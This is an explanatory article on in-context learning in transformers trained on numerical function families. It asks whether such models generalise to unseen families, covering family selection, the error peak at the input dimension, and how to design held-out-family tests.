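# Do in-context learners generalise to function families they were not trained on?

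## Learning a function from examples in a prompt

In-context learning is when a model infers a task from input-output examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and the prompt is the input a user gives the trained model. Most machine learning handles a new task by adjusting the weights on many labelled examples, whereas an in-context learner uses a handful of examples in its input.

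Given the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a large language model will very probably continue with "dog", although the prompt contains no instruction to translate from French. The two completed pairs are the prompt examples, and "chien" is the query, the new input whose output the model must predict.

The term "in-context learning" comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They typically gave the model between 10 and 100 examples of a task, and found that larger models gained more from the examples than smaller ones. They could not tell whether GPT-3 learned new tasks "from scratch" or recognised tasks from its training. Translation clearly had to come from training, since seeing two other words translated does not reveal the French for "dog". Unscrambling the letters of a word, or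 using an invented word after one definition, seemed to them more likely to be learned on the spot. Because the training set was drawn from much of the web, it is very hard to check which of these tasks appeared in it.

### The numerical set-up

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) got round this in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* by using numbers instead of text. They trained small models from scratch on data they had generated themselves, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. Researchers still use their set-up. *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (2026), for example, poses the problem in nearly the same terms.

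In this setting a task is one function f. A function family is a set of functions that share a form and differ in their parameters, such as all linear functions of 20 variables, which differ only in their 20 coefficients. To make one training prompt, the experimenter draws a function f at random from the family, draws some random inputs, computes the output for each, and writes them in a row:

x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, xₙ, f(xₙ), xₙ₊₁

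The model must return a single number close to f(xₙ₊₁). Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error, averaged over a great many such prompts and over every position in each prompt:

average of [ M(x₁, f(x₁), …, xᵢ, f(xᵢ), xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ₊₁) ]², for i = 0, 1, …, n

Here M is the model's prediction. The average runs over all positions, so one model is trained to predict from no examples, from one, from two and so on. Each new prompt normally comes with a new function, so memorising any one function is of little use. The error falls when the model gets better at using the examples to make a prediction, which is why *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) describes this kind of training as learning a learning algorithm.

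For example, suppose the family is the linear functions of two variables with no constant term, f(a, b) = ua + vb. The prompt gives the output 2 for the input (1, 0) and −1 for (0, 1), and the query is (3, 2). The first example implies u = 2 and the second implies v = −1, so the prediction is 2 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 4.

The answer, 4, appears nowhere in the prompt, and copying the output of the closest example, (1, 0), would have given 2. The answer also depends on the function family, because 2a − b + ab fits both examples too but gives 10 at the query. The two examples determine the answer only if one already assumes that the function is linear, and a model can get that assumption only from its training or its design.

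### Least squares, Bayesian prediction and attention

Least squares is the standard way to fit a linear function. It picks the coefficients that make the sum of squared errors on the examples as small as possible. When there are fewer examples than coefficients, many choices fit perfectly, and the usual convention takes the one with the smallest coefficients. After the first example above, u must be 2 and v could be anything, so this convention sets v = 0 and predicts 6; the second example moves the prediction to 4. If the outputs contain noise, statisticians often use ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The solution is

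w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the example inputs, y lists their outputs and I is the identity matrix. In the worked case this simply divides both coefficients by 1 + λ. With λ = 1 they shrink to 1 and −½, and the prediction falls from 4 to 2.

Bayesian prediction starts from a prior, a probability for every possible task before any example arrives. In the numerical set-up, the prior is the distribution from which the experimenter draws the training functions. Each example raises the probability of the tasks that fit it and lowers the rest, and the prediction is the average output across tasks, weighted by these updated probabilities. Under squared error, this average (the posterior mean) is the best possible prediction, as *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) explains for this set-up. For linear functions whose coefficients have a Gaussian prior with mean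 zero and variance τ², and whose outputs carry Gaussian noise of variance σ², it is exactly the ridge regression prediction with λ = σ²/τ².

Trained models come close to this ideal. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, on linear functions of eight variables. Without noise, the model's predictions differed from those of least squares by a squared error of less than 0.01 for almost any number of examples, and were much further from those of nearest-neighbour averaging. With noise, the ridge penalty that best described the model was the Bayesian one at every noise level they tried. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports a similarly small gap for a transformer trained on several families at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the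 network as approximating the input-output map that Bayes' rule would define. These results don't show that the network stores an explicit list of tasks and their probabilities.

In the Bayesian view, a task with zero prior probability keeps zero probability however many examples arrive, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by how well the task fits the examples. An ideal predictor whose prior covers only noisy straight lines would therefore treat a parabola as a straight line with a lot of noise. But a real network has had to match the ideal predictor only on the kinds of prompt used in training, and the training objective doesn't directly constrain its output on other kinds. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) describes two ways in which theorists treat a trained transformer, as an approximation to a Bayes rule or as an algorithm that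 runs on the prompt. The two descriptions can coincide on linear functions, since least squares fits both, but they can imply different outputs on a prompt unlike any in training.

Attention is the operation by which a transformer moves information between the parts of its prompt. Each position in the prompt carries a list of numbers. The network computes a score sᵢ between the current position and each position i it can draw on, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and adds up transformed copies of the lists in those proportions:

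weight of position i = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose the score measures how similar the query is to each example input, and the lists contain the example outputs. One round of attention then returns a weighted average of the outputs, and if nearly all the weight falls on one example, the result is nearest-example lookup. In the worked case any such average lies between −1 and 2, so it cannot reach 4. Transformers can compute more than a weighted average because they stack many rounds of attention with other computations in between. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a fixed number of layers can perform one step of gradient descent (adjusting the coefficients slightly in the direction that reduces the error) on a linear problem. The proof shows that some setting of the weights can do this, but training may find a different setting. In their experiments, one-layer models came closest to a single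 gradient step, though not very close, while models with eight or more layers matched least squares.

### The first experiments

Garg and colleagues tried four function families, all with 20 input variables, and trained a separate transformer for each. Their main model had 9.5 million weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. The table gives its errors alongside those of the established methods they compared it with, scaled so that always answering zero gives an error of 1.

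| Family | Prompt examples | Transformer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear functions | 40 | 0.0006 | Least squares: 0 |
| Sparse linear functions (3 of 20 coefficients are non-zero) | 10 | 0.09 | Lasso: 0.08 |
| Two-layer neural networks with 100 hidden units | 100 | 0.17 | Same kind of network, trained on the prompt examples: 0.17 |
| Decision trees of depth 4 | 100 | 0.12 | XGBoost: 0.62 |

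Lasso is a variant of least squares that favours solutions with few non-zero coefficients, and XGBoost is a widely used program that combines many decision trees. A good part of the transformer's advantage over XGBoost came from prior knowledge of the function family. The transformer had trained on millions of trees of this kind, in which each branch depends only on whether one input is positive or negative, while XGBoost started each prompt with no such background. When Garg and colleagues gave XGBoost only the signs of the inputs, its error fell to 0.31, still well above the transformer's.

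Garg and colleagues checked whether the linear model could simply have stored the functions it was trained on. There were about 32 million sets of coefficients in training, but these are spread so thinly in 20 dimensions that picking the best one for each test function would still leave an error of about 0.22. The model's error with 40 examples was below 0.001. They then trained another model on only 10,000 distinct functions. Its error stayed close to that of the original, although the best stored function would now have been off by about 0.5. Retrieval of stored functions cannot explain these results, and Garg and colleagues concluded that the model had acquired some more general algorithm for linear functions.

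Garg and colleagues tested how well the model generalised under two kinds of shift. In the first, the whole prompt differed from those in training. Noise in the outputs did little harm, and the error stayed near that of least squares except when the number of examples was close to 20. Tripling the coefficients raised the error at 40 examples from 0.0006 to 0.028, and tripling the inputs raised it to 0.58, a serious failure. In the second, the query came from a different region than the prompt examples. They fixed the sign of each coordinate across all the example inputs and let the query fall anywhere. With 40 examples the error was 0.004, far below that of averaging the nearest neighbours, so the model probably did not rely on finding similar inputs.

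Later work casts doubt on the claim of generality. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, trained more than 30 models on the simplest case, f(x) = ax + b, and widened the range of a and b at test time. A 12-layer model had practically no error when the spread was up to twice that of training. At ten times the training spread, its squared error was 73.5, whereas averaging the three nearest examples gave about 4. The models' predictions stayed within fixed limits, often near the largest and smallest values in training. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, found the same failure for polynomials of degree one to six. They traced part of it to a final rescaling step, common in transformers, that puts a hard limit on the size of the output, but a model trained without that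 step still failed on large coefficients. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) also found trained transformers brittle where gradient descent is not. Unlike least squares, whatever these models compute evidently does not work equally well on coefficients of any size.

All of these tests used functions from the family that the model had trained on. A linear function with new or very large coefficients is still linear, and a new decision tree of depth 4 still belongs to the family of depth-4 trees. Garg and colleagues made one exception by giving linear functions to the model trained on two-layer networks. Its error was 0.34 with 20 examples and 0.01 with 100. It did about as well as a small network trained on the same examples at first, but somewhat worse by the end. However, the family of two-layer networks already includes linear functions.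 The hidden units compute max(0, z), and z = max(0, z) − max(0, −z), so two of them are enough to build any linear function.

The results therefore show that a transformer can learn new members of a known family, at least within the range that training covered. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) ask whether a model can also predict well from examples of a function that belongs to none of its training families. The model would have to infer the function's form, as well as its coefficients, from the prompt. A test of this would need a family that no training family contains or closely approximates.

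## What makes a function family unseen, and how to test it

A function in a test prompt can differ slightly or greatly from the training functions. Suppose a model has trained on two families of functions of one variable, the lines ax and the waves b cos x, with a and b between −1 and 1. The table lists four kinds of shift, from mildest to most severe.

| Shift | Test functions | Example |
|---|---|---|
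| New parameters from the trained range | ax or b cos x, with a and b between −1 and 1 | 0.37x |
| Parameters outside the range | ax or b cos x, with a or b beyond ±1 | 5x |
| Combination of trained families | ax + b cos x, ax · b cos x, or b cos(ax) | 0.5x + 0.8 cos x |
| New form | 1 if x > c, otherwise 0 | A step at c = 0.3 |

The step function is a new form because it has a jump, while lines, cosines and all their finite sums, products and compositions are smooth. However, a sum of enough cosines with different frequencies can approximate a step as closely as you like, except right at the jump. Whether a function counts as a combination or a new form therefore depends on how many operations a test allows, and the test should state that limit.

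A line with a new slope, such as 5x, is still a line, so only combinations of trained families and new functional forms can be unseen families. A combination counts as unseen only if no trained family already contains it or closely approximates it.

### Why writers disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, use "task" for a whole function family, such as φ sin x for every real φ, and "problem" for a set of families. Their base problem consists of φ sin x, φ cos x, φ sin 2x and φ cos 2x. They build further problems by combining two families, for example by addition:

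F₁ + F₂ = { f₁(x; φ₁) + f₂(x; φ₂) : f₁ in F₁, f₂ in F₂ }

Products f₁(x) × f₂(x) and compositions f₁(f₂(x)) work the same way. They then distinguish three kinds of generalisation:

- Intra-task: the model trains on some members of a family and must predict the others.
- Intra-problem: the model trains on the base families and a few combinations, and must predict the remaining combinations.
- Inter-problem: the model trains on the base families alone and must predict the combinations.

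The intra-problem and inter-problem tests both use unseen families, but only intra-problem training includes any examples of combining. In the experiments, models usually passed the intra-problem test and failed the inter-problem one. None of the three definitions covers a new form.

Other writers apply the phrase "out of distribution" to milder shifts. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on linear functions of ten variables whose coefficient vectors had length one and pointed within a fixed angle of a chosen direction. They then tested the models on functions whose vectors pointed outside that angle. The test functions had zero probability in training, but they were still linear.

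In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) define a task as unsupported if it had zero probability of occurring in training. By that standard, 5x is as new as a step function if neither could have occurred in training. They add that a model may still carry out an unsupported task as a chain of supported ones if someone supplies the plan. For b cos(ax), the model would compute ax and then its cosine. Each stage belongs to a familiar family, so a prompt tests an unseen family only if it gives x and the final output without the intermediate values.

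Sums of training functions are the most contested case. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model on functions that were each a multiple of cos πx, cos 2πx or cos 3πx. The model predicted weighted sums of all three with negligible error, although it had not been trained on sums. A model trained only on multiples of cos πx did worse the further the test function moved from that family.

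If each cosine is a family, the sums form an unseen family. But one could also take the family to be all functions a cos πx + b cos 2πx + c cos 3πx. Training then covered the three axes of a single parameter space, and the sums are only new parameter values. Kwon and colleagues take this second view. They prove a matching result for linear functions and a simplified transformer with one attention layer. When the training coefficients come from several subspaces (lines or planes through the origin, or their higher-dimensional equivalents), the trained model in effect projects onto the whole space that these span, and so handles any task inside it. When they come from a single subspace of dimension r and the test coefficients from another at angle θ, the squared error with long prompts tends to

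r sin²θ + σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Kwon and colleagues suspect that many reported successes on new tasks happened inside the span of the training tasks.

The span of the training functions can't fully explain when a model generalises, since the model of Yadlowsky and colleagues failed on sums of a line and a cosine after training on both. One difference is that their cosines varied in frequency, so no small fixed set of coefficients describes all the possible sums. It seems safest to call a sum unseen when no single trained family contains or closely approximates it, and then to check whether a model that succeeds has learned more than the span.

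### When families overlap

Every sparse linear function is a linear function, so the sparse family is not unseen for a model trained on dense linear functions, in which all the coefficients are non-zero. Poor performance can still make it look unseen. Given 10 examples of a function with 20 coefficients, of which two are non-zero, Lasso can often find those two, whereas a learner whose prior favours dense functions will do much worse until it has 20 noiseless examples, because that prior does not favour setting most coefficients to zero.

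The sparse family, however, doesn't contain the dense one. If a model is trained on functions with two non-zero coefficients, its training data includes no dense functions, each of which is a sum of ten such functions. Yadlowsky and colleagues treated sparse and dense functions as separate families and tested transfer both ways, but only the transfer from sparse to dense involves an unseen family.

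Two-layer ReLU networks, whose hidden units compute max(0, z), overlap with linear functions even more than their ability to represent them suggests. Each hidden unit splits into two parts:

max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2

The part z/2 is linear in the inputs. With the random weights and symmetric inputs that Garg and colleagues used, the two parts have equal average squares and are uncorrelated, so on average half of a network's squared output comes from a linear function. Practically every prompt used to train a model on such networks therefore contains a linear component, and the model's success on linear functions is only weak evidence that it can learn a new family. Yadlowsky and colleagues suggest a related explanation for the same kind of transfer: ReLU networks can approximate linear functions locally. The reverse test has a similar problem, because a model trained only on linear functions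 could halve its error on ReLU networks, given enough examples, just by fitting the linear part.

Whether a function family is unseen depends on the inputs as well as the formula, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough range. If the inputs stay within a distance h of some point, and the second derivative never exceeds M in size, the tangent at that point is off by at most Mh²/2. For sin x with inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, the line y = x is off by less than 0.0002, so a model trained on lines would appear to have learned sines. With inputs between −3 and 3, the same line is off by 2.86 at the ends.

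Zhang and colleagues chose sines and cosines to limit overlap. Sinusoids of different frequencies are orthogonal, which means that their product averages to zero over a full period, so fitting one captures nothing of another. But this doesn't protect products of families, because

φ₁ sin x × φ₂ cos x = ½ φ₁φ₂ sin 2x

and the right-hand side belongs to the trained family φ sin 2x. By the formula, this product is not an unseen family at all. Oddly, Zhang and colleagues report a far higher error on it than on sin 2x for their model without combinations in training, which the formula alone does not explain.

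### Three meanings of interpolation

A common claim is that in-context learners "only interpolate". Its meaning depends on whether the interpolation is between inputs, tasks or function families.

A model interpolates between inputs when the query lies among the example inputs, as 2 lies between 1 and 3. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines this as falling inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape that contains every data point. The paper argues that this almost never happens in more than 100 dimensions. It is already rare in 20 dimensions, where even the origin, the centre of the distribution, lies inside the hull of 40 Gaussian example inputs only half the time, and a typical query is much further out. By this definition, the linear model of Garg and colleagues was extrapolating on nearly every prompt,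 although all the functions came from its training family.

A model interpolates between tasks when it predicts for parameter values between those it trained on, such as a slope of 2 after training on slopes of 1 and 3. Predicting the sums of cosines in the experiment by Kwon and colleagues also counts as interpolation if one accepts their single parameter space.

Interpolation between families means blending the predictions that different families would give. Yadlowsky and colleagues saw this between sparse and dense linear functions at intermediate sparsity. Blending is easy to confuse with fitting a sum. Suppose the true function is x + cos x and the prompt contains many examples spread evenly around zero. The best-fitting line is x and the best-fitting wave is cos x. The correct prediction adds these two fits, but an equal blend gives ½x + ½ cos x, which is half the right answer. A model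 can become very good at weighing families against each other without learning to add them.

### Measuring the distance from training

For linear functions, the angle between coefficient vectors or subspaces is a natural distance, as in the formula r sin²θ + σ². Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, instead compare covariance matrices, which record how much the coefficients vary in each direction. A simple measure of mismatch is

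(1/d) · trace(C_test C_train⁻¹)

where d is the number of coefficients. If the two matrices share the same axes, this is the test variance divided by the training variance, averaged over directions. Suppose that two coefficients had variances of 1.5 and 0.5 in training. Test tasks that vary only in the first, with variance 2, score 0.67. Test tasks that vary only in the second, by the same amount, score 2, because training covered that direction less.

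The measure that Letey and colleagues prefer also accounts for noise, short prompts and a limited number of training tasks. In a two-layer transformer, its ranking of test distributions had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the error, against 0.96 for the simple measure. It isn't an ordinary distance, because in their solvable model the error is lowest when all the test tasks lie along the direction that varied most in training, not when the test distribution equals the training distribution. The measure also applies only to linear functions; a sine, for example, has no coefficient vector to compare.

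Wasserstein distances avoid this limitation. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, represent each task as a probability distribution over input-output pairs. The Wasserstein distance between two tasks is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For two functions with the same input distribution, it is at most the average gap between their outputs. Liu and colleagues then apply the idea again one level up. The distance D(P, Q) between the training distribution of tasks, P, and the test distribution, Q, is the smallest average distance between tasks over all ways of matching P to Q. Their transfer bound is

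|R_P(f) − R_Q(f)| ≤ C · D(P, Q), with C = L_ℓ (L_f + √2 · max{1, L_f})

R_P(f) and R_Q(f) are the average losses of the predictor f on tasks from P and Q. L_ℓ and L_f limit how fast the loss and the predictor's output can change as their arguments change. The loss therefore grows at most linearly with the distance, provided inputs and outputs stay within a bounded region.

This guarantee is useful for a small shift but very weak for distant families. With squared error and outputs and predictions between −1 and 1, the largest possible loss and L_ℓ are both 4. If L_f is 1, then C is about 9.7, and the bound allows any possible loss beyond a distance of 0.41. If L_f is 10, the same happens beyond 0.04. Deep networks may well have a large L_f, since the proof compounds a constant for every layer.

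The bound also holds for a predictor that outputs zero for every prompt, so it can't separate a model that learns from one that doesn't. The distance between two functions also doesn't reliably indicate whether they have the same form. Adding a ripple of height 0.01 to a line moves it by at most 0.01, although the result combines function families. A much steeper line is far from the original but is still a line. Liu and colleagues' example of a task shift is a change in the coefficients of linear functions.

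### A held-out-family test

A sound test starts by keeping a whole family out of training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, trained three GPT-2 models from scratch, one on linear functions of 20 variables, one on quadratics of the form w₁x₁² + … + w₂₀x₂₀², and one on two-layer ReLU networks. They tested each model on all three families. Linear functions and these quadratics make a clean pair because, when the inputs are symmetric around zero, the best linear fit to such a quadratic is no better than predicting zero everywhere. The ReLU networks are less clean because they have a linear part.

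Test outputs should be on the same scale as training outputs. Otherwise, a model may fail because the numbers are large and not because the form is new. Yadlowsky and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every family the same variance. When two training mixtures are compared, they should also contain the same number of families. Zhang and colleagues gave the model trained without combinations an extra family, φ sin 3x, to match the one combination in the other model's training mixture.

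The experimenter then needs several points of comparison, each tested on the same prompts:

- The best fit from each trained family, which is what family selection could achieve. Wang and colleagues obtained it by fitting a member of the trained family to the prompt examples with gradient descent. Given the result of Kwon and colleagues, the best weighted sum of trained families belongs here too.
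- A learner that knows the new family, such as least squares on the squared inputs for the quadratics. Its error shows how much the examples reveal to someone who already has the right form.
- A transformer of the same design that has trained on the held-out family. If it fails as well, the family may simply be too hard for that design.
- Simple baselines, such as always answering zero or copying from the nearest example.

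The next step is to plot the error against the number of examples, within the prompt lengths used in training. A learner that knows the quadratic form needs 20 noiseless examples to find its 20 coefficients. A linear fit to the same data never does better than answering zero, and it does much worse at around 20 examples, where it has just enough coefficients to pass through every example but often needs extreme values to do so. Wang and colleagues saw this peak in error, which a single measurement at 40 examples would have missed, when they tested their linear and quadratic models on unfamiliar functions. It is a strong sign that the models were still fitting the family they were trained on.

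The last part of the test is to query the model away from the examples but inside the trained input range, especially where the candidate fits disagree. With one variable, the experimenter can fix the examples and sweep the query across the whole range, as Zhang and colleagues did after 39 examples. In 20 dimensions, Garg and colleagues tried queries orthogonal to all the example inputs. The examples contain no information about a linear function's value at such a query, so the best guess is zero. Their model's error was close to that of always answering zero. A much lower error would have suggested that the test leaked information about the answer.

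| Result on the held-out family | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The error follows that of the best fit from a trained family | Family selection |
| The error beats every single trained family but only equals the best weighted sum | The model covers the span of its training families |
| The error keeps falling below both as examples accumulate, including at distant queries | Evidence for a more general procedure |
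| The error is low near the examples and high elsewhere | Local averaging or nearest-example lookup |
| The error equals that of the learner that knows the family after only a few examples | Probably an overlap with training |
| The error is higher than that of every trained-family fit | No usable method for such prompts, or numbers outside the trained range |
| A model trained on the held-out family fails too | Nothing about generalisation |

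A learner that doesn't know the form of a function has to use some of its examples to find it, so it should lag behind one that knows the form already. If a model shows no lag on a supposedly unseen family, the most likely explanation is that training supplied the form, unless the network's design happens to favour it. Success would be more convincing if the model's predictions started near the best trained-family fit and approached those of the specialised learner only as examples accumulated. The result should also recur when the experimenter holds out a different family, since any one family may overlap with training in a way nobody has noticed.

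## Choosing among the families seen in training

Family selection is the simplest explanation of how a model responds to an unseen family. On this view, the model selects the trained family closest to the prompt examples, fits a member of that family to them, and uses the fitted function to answer the query. After training on lines and cosines, it would treat 0.9x + 0.1 cos x as the line 0.9x and be off by at most 0.1. It would do badly on an equal mix of the two because neither family fits.

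This explanation claims that models choose well among the function families they were trained on, and the evidence for that is strong. It also claims that they do nothing more than this when a prompt comes from outside those families, which is much harder to establish.

### Telling two known families apart

Yadlowsky and colleagues trained transformers with 9.5 million weights, the design Garg and colleagues had used, on mixtures of two function families. A share w of the training prompts came from one family and the rest from the other. They drew on four families: dense linear functions of 20 variables, sparse linear functions with two non-zero coefficients, two-layer ReLU networks with 100 hidden units, and cosines of one variable, b cos(2πωx). Each training run used about a billion prompts.

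One experiment compared a model trained on equal shares of dense and sparse linear functions with two specialists, each trained on only one family. Given 16 examples, the mixture model did about as well as each specialist on that specialist's own family. It could not have done this by treating every prompt alike, because 16 examples are enough to find a sparse function's two non-zero coefficients but not to determine a dense function's 20. On dense functions, least squares would still leave a fifth of the output variance unexplained. Models trained on other shares of the two families also came close to the specialists, and the small gaps shrank quickly with more examples. A mixture of dense linear functions and ReLU networks gave similar results.

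An ideal predictor would almost always need only three noiseless examples to tell these families apart. There are 190 ways to choose two coefficients out of 20. Any of these pairs can fit two examples exactly, but if the function is sparse, normally only the right pair also fits a third. If the function is dense, almost no pair will fit all three. Networks need enough capacity to come close to this ideal. A model with 1.2 million weights did about as well as the full-sized one on dense prompts, but significantly worse on sparse prompts.

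Yadlowsky and colleagues then varied the number of non-zero coefficients in the test functions. On very sparse and very dense functions, the mixture model's predictions were nearly identical to those of the matching specialist. At about four non-zero coefficients, they fell between the two specialists' predictions. An exact Bayesian predictor would instead put all its weight on the dense family, because some dense function always fits 16 noiseless examples of a function with four non-zero coefficients, while no function with two does. The network acts more like a predictor that allows for a little noise.

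The blending did not carry over to families that differ more. A model trained on lines and cosines predicted well on either family. On a weighted sum of the two, its predictions were reasonable when one part dominated, but erratic and with little relation to the examples when both parts contributed substantially. A model trained only on lines at least came close to the best-fitting line.

If the network were selecting a family, even a poor choice should give a recognisable line or cosine, so family selection does not explain the erratic output. The cause may be that the training outputs contained no noise. Without noise, enough examples of a line plus a cosine rule out every trained function, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and the ideal predictor has no defined answer. Training also never penalised the network's output on such prompts. However, Yadlowsky and colleagues report similar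 results with noisy outputs. If those results include the sums, this explanation is incomplete, because Bayes' rule gives a definite answer when there is noise.

They also tested cosines with unusual frequencies, which are new parameter values within a family seen in training. Training frequencies averaged 1, and fewer than one in 10 million fell below 0.01 or above 5. The model predicted well at fairly rare frequencies but failed at extreme ones that had practically never appeared in training. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves that the posterior concentrates on the true task as examples accumulate, provided the task had positive weight in training. The frequency distribution gives some weight to every positive frequency, so an ideal predictor would eventually succeed even at the extreme ones. The failure therefore comes from the network's approximation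 to the ideal predictor, which is poor where training data is very scarce.

### The error peak at 20 examples

Wang and colleagues trained each model on a single family (linear, quadratic or ReLU) and tested it on the others. With enough examples, each model's error came close to the error obtained by using gradient descent to fit a function from its training family to the prompt. For example, the model trained on linear functions predicted quadratics about as badly as a fitted linear function does.

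The earlier transfer experiment by Garg and colleagues fits this pattern. Their model, trained on functions from ReLU networks, learned linear functions about as fast as a ReLU network trained on the same examples, and much more slowly than least squares.

Two methods can have similar errors and still make different predictions, so matching error curves are only moderate evidence. The linear and quadratic models' errors peaked at exactly 20 examples, the number of input variables, which is more specific evidence.

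Unregularised least squares (least squares without a penalty on large coefficients) has a peak in the same place. Suppose a linear fit receives n examples of a quadratic function of 20 variables. The best linear approximation is zero everywhere, so the outputs are, for the purposes of the fit, pure noise. If they behaved exactly like independent noise, the average squared error, relative to always answering zero, would be

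1 + n/(19 − n) for n below 19, and 1 + 20/(n − 21) for n above 21

This gives 2.1 with 10 examples, 19 with 18, 21 with 22, and 2.05 with 40. Between 19 and 21 examples the average is infinite, because the fit sometimes needs enormous coefficients to pass through every point. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes this effect, known as double descent, in which the error of a linear fit found by gradient descent peaks when the number of examples equals the number of dimensions.

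The peak rules out several other methods. Fitting the correct quadratic form would give zero error at 20 noiseless examples. Averaging over the nearest examples gives no reason to expect a peak at 20 in particular. Fitting linear and squared terms together would involve 40 coefficients, so any peak would come at 40 examples. A suitable penalty on large coefficients would also remove the peak. *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023) notes in its survey of earlier work that optimally regularised regression doesn't show one. The models were trained on noiseless outputs, which did not encourage them to learn such a penalty. The linear model of Garg and colleagues, also trained without noise, had the same peak when they added noise to its prompts.

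*Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) finds double descent peaks in neural networks, at the point where a model first has just enough freedom to fit its data exactly, so Wang and colleagues go too far in calling the curve unique to linear regression. The position of the peak identifies the method. It suggests an unregularised fit with 20 coefficients, which describes both the linear and the quadratic family. To tell those two apart, one has to look at which functions the model eventually fits well.

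There are two reasons not to equate these models with least squares. First, the gradient-descent fits used for comparison ran for only 1,000 steps with a small learning rate. Stopping early has much the same effect as penalising large coefficients, which may be why the match was close only with many examples. Second, the match depends on scale. If all the example outputs are ten times larger, the least-squares prediction is ten times larger too. When Naim and colleagues tried this kind of rescaling on transformers trained on straight lines, the predictions grew much less than the outputs.

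### Three trained families and four new ones

Wang and colleagues next trained a GPT-2 model on all three families and compared it with the three single-family models on functions that none of them had seen. The test functions were weighted sums of the square roots of the inputs, weighted sums of their cubes, linear functions plus quadratics, and two-layer networks with sigmoid units (smooth S-shaped curves) in place of ReLU units. In each case the model trained on all three families did about as well as the best single-family model. They conclude that a model can pick the most suitable trained family even when the test function belongs to none of them.

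The experiment does not settle whether the mixture model selects among its training families, because the model trained on ReLU networks was the best single-family model on all four tests. A mixture model that used its ReLU method on every unfamiliar prompt would have produced the same results. Showing selection would require tests on which the best family differs.

ReLU networks can also fit many functions that they can't represent exactly. The next table shows the share of the average squared output that the best member of each trained family would leave unexplained, even with unlimited examples. The figures are for Gaussian inputs in 20 dimensions and ReLU networks with as many hidden units as they need.

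| Test function | Linear function | Quadratic | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Linear plus quadratic | 75% | 25% | 2% |
| Cubic | 40% | 100% | 40% |

The ReLU networks in these experiments have no constant terms inside their hidden units, so doubling every input doubles their output, whereas it quadruples the output of a quadratic. This difference hardly matters in 20 dimensions, because random input vectors have similar lengths, and a large enough network can approximate the quadratic to within about 2%. Under the definition of an unseen family, neither quadratics nor linear-plus-quadratic functions are clearly unseen for a model trained on such networks.

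Cubics are a better test because these networks can capture only the linear part of a cubic. When every input changes sign, a cubic changes sign too, but the absolute-value part of each hidden unit stays the same. With enough examples, the networks therefore have no advantage over a linear fit. The ReLU-trained model probably did better because it had learned to handle outputs that are only partly linear, which would help it avoid the error peak.

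The scale of the outputs also differed between the tests. Under Wang and colleagues' definitions, the average squared output is 20 for linear functions, 60 for quadratics and 300 for cubics, so part of any failure on cubics could come from the larger outputs. The square-root test is hard to interpret because about half of all Gaussian inputs are negative, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how they took the roots of those inputs.

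### The selection rule

Wang and colleagues also derive a rule for how much weight each trained task should receive, building on work by Lin and Lee. They assume that the training tasks come from a Gaussian mixture with several clusters. Cluster m supplies a share π_m of the prompts. Its coefficient vectors are centred on w_m, and the average inputs of its prompts are centred on μ_m. Inputs have variance σ_x² in each direction, and outputs contain noise of variance σ_y². They also assume that the model reaches the lowest possible training loss and therefore makes exact Bayesian predictions, which real networks only approximate.

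The rule is easiest to derive if every task in a cluster sits exactly at its centre. The probability of the prompt under cluster m then depends on two sums:

E_m = Σ (yᵢ − w_m · xᵢ)², the squared error of the cluster's function on the prompt examples

D_m = Σ ‖xᵢ − μ_m‖², the squared distance of the inputs, including the query, from the cluster's centre

Under Gaussian noise, the probability of the outputs is proportional to exp(−E_m / 2σ_y²), and that of the inputs to exp(−D_m / 2σ_x²). Bayes' rule multiplies both by the cluster's share of training:

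new weight of m ∝ π_m · exp(−E_m / 2σ_y²) · exp(−D_m / 2σ_x²)

For two clusters α and β, the ratio of the new weights is

(π_α / π_β) · exp[ (E_β − E_α) / 2σ_y² + (D_β − D_α) / 2σ_x² ]

The model predicts with a weighted average of the clusters' functions. It gives more weight to clusters whose functions have low error on the prompt and whose inputs resemble those in the prompt. It can do this even when the true function doesn't belong to any cluster.

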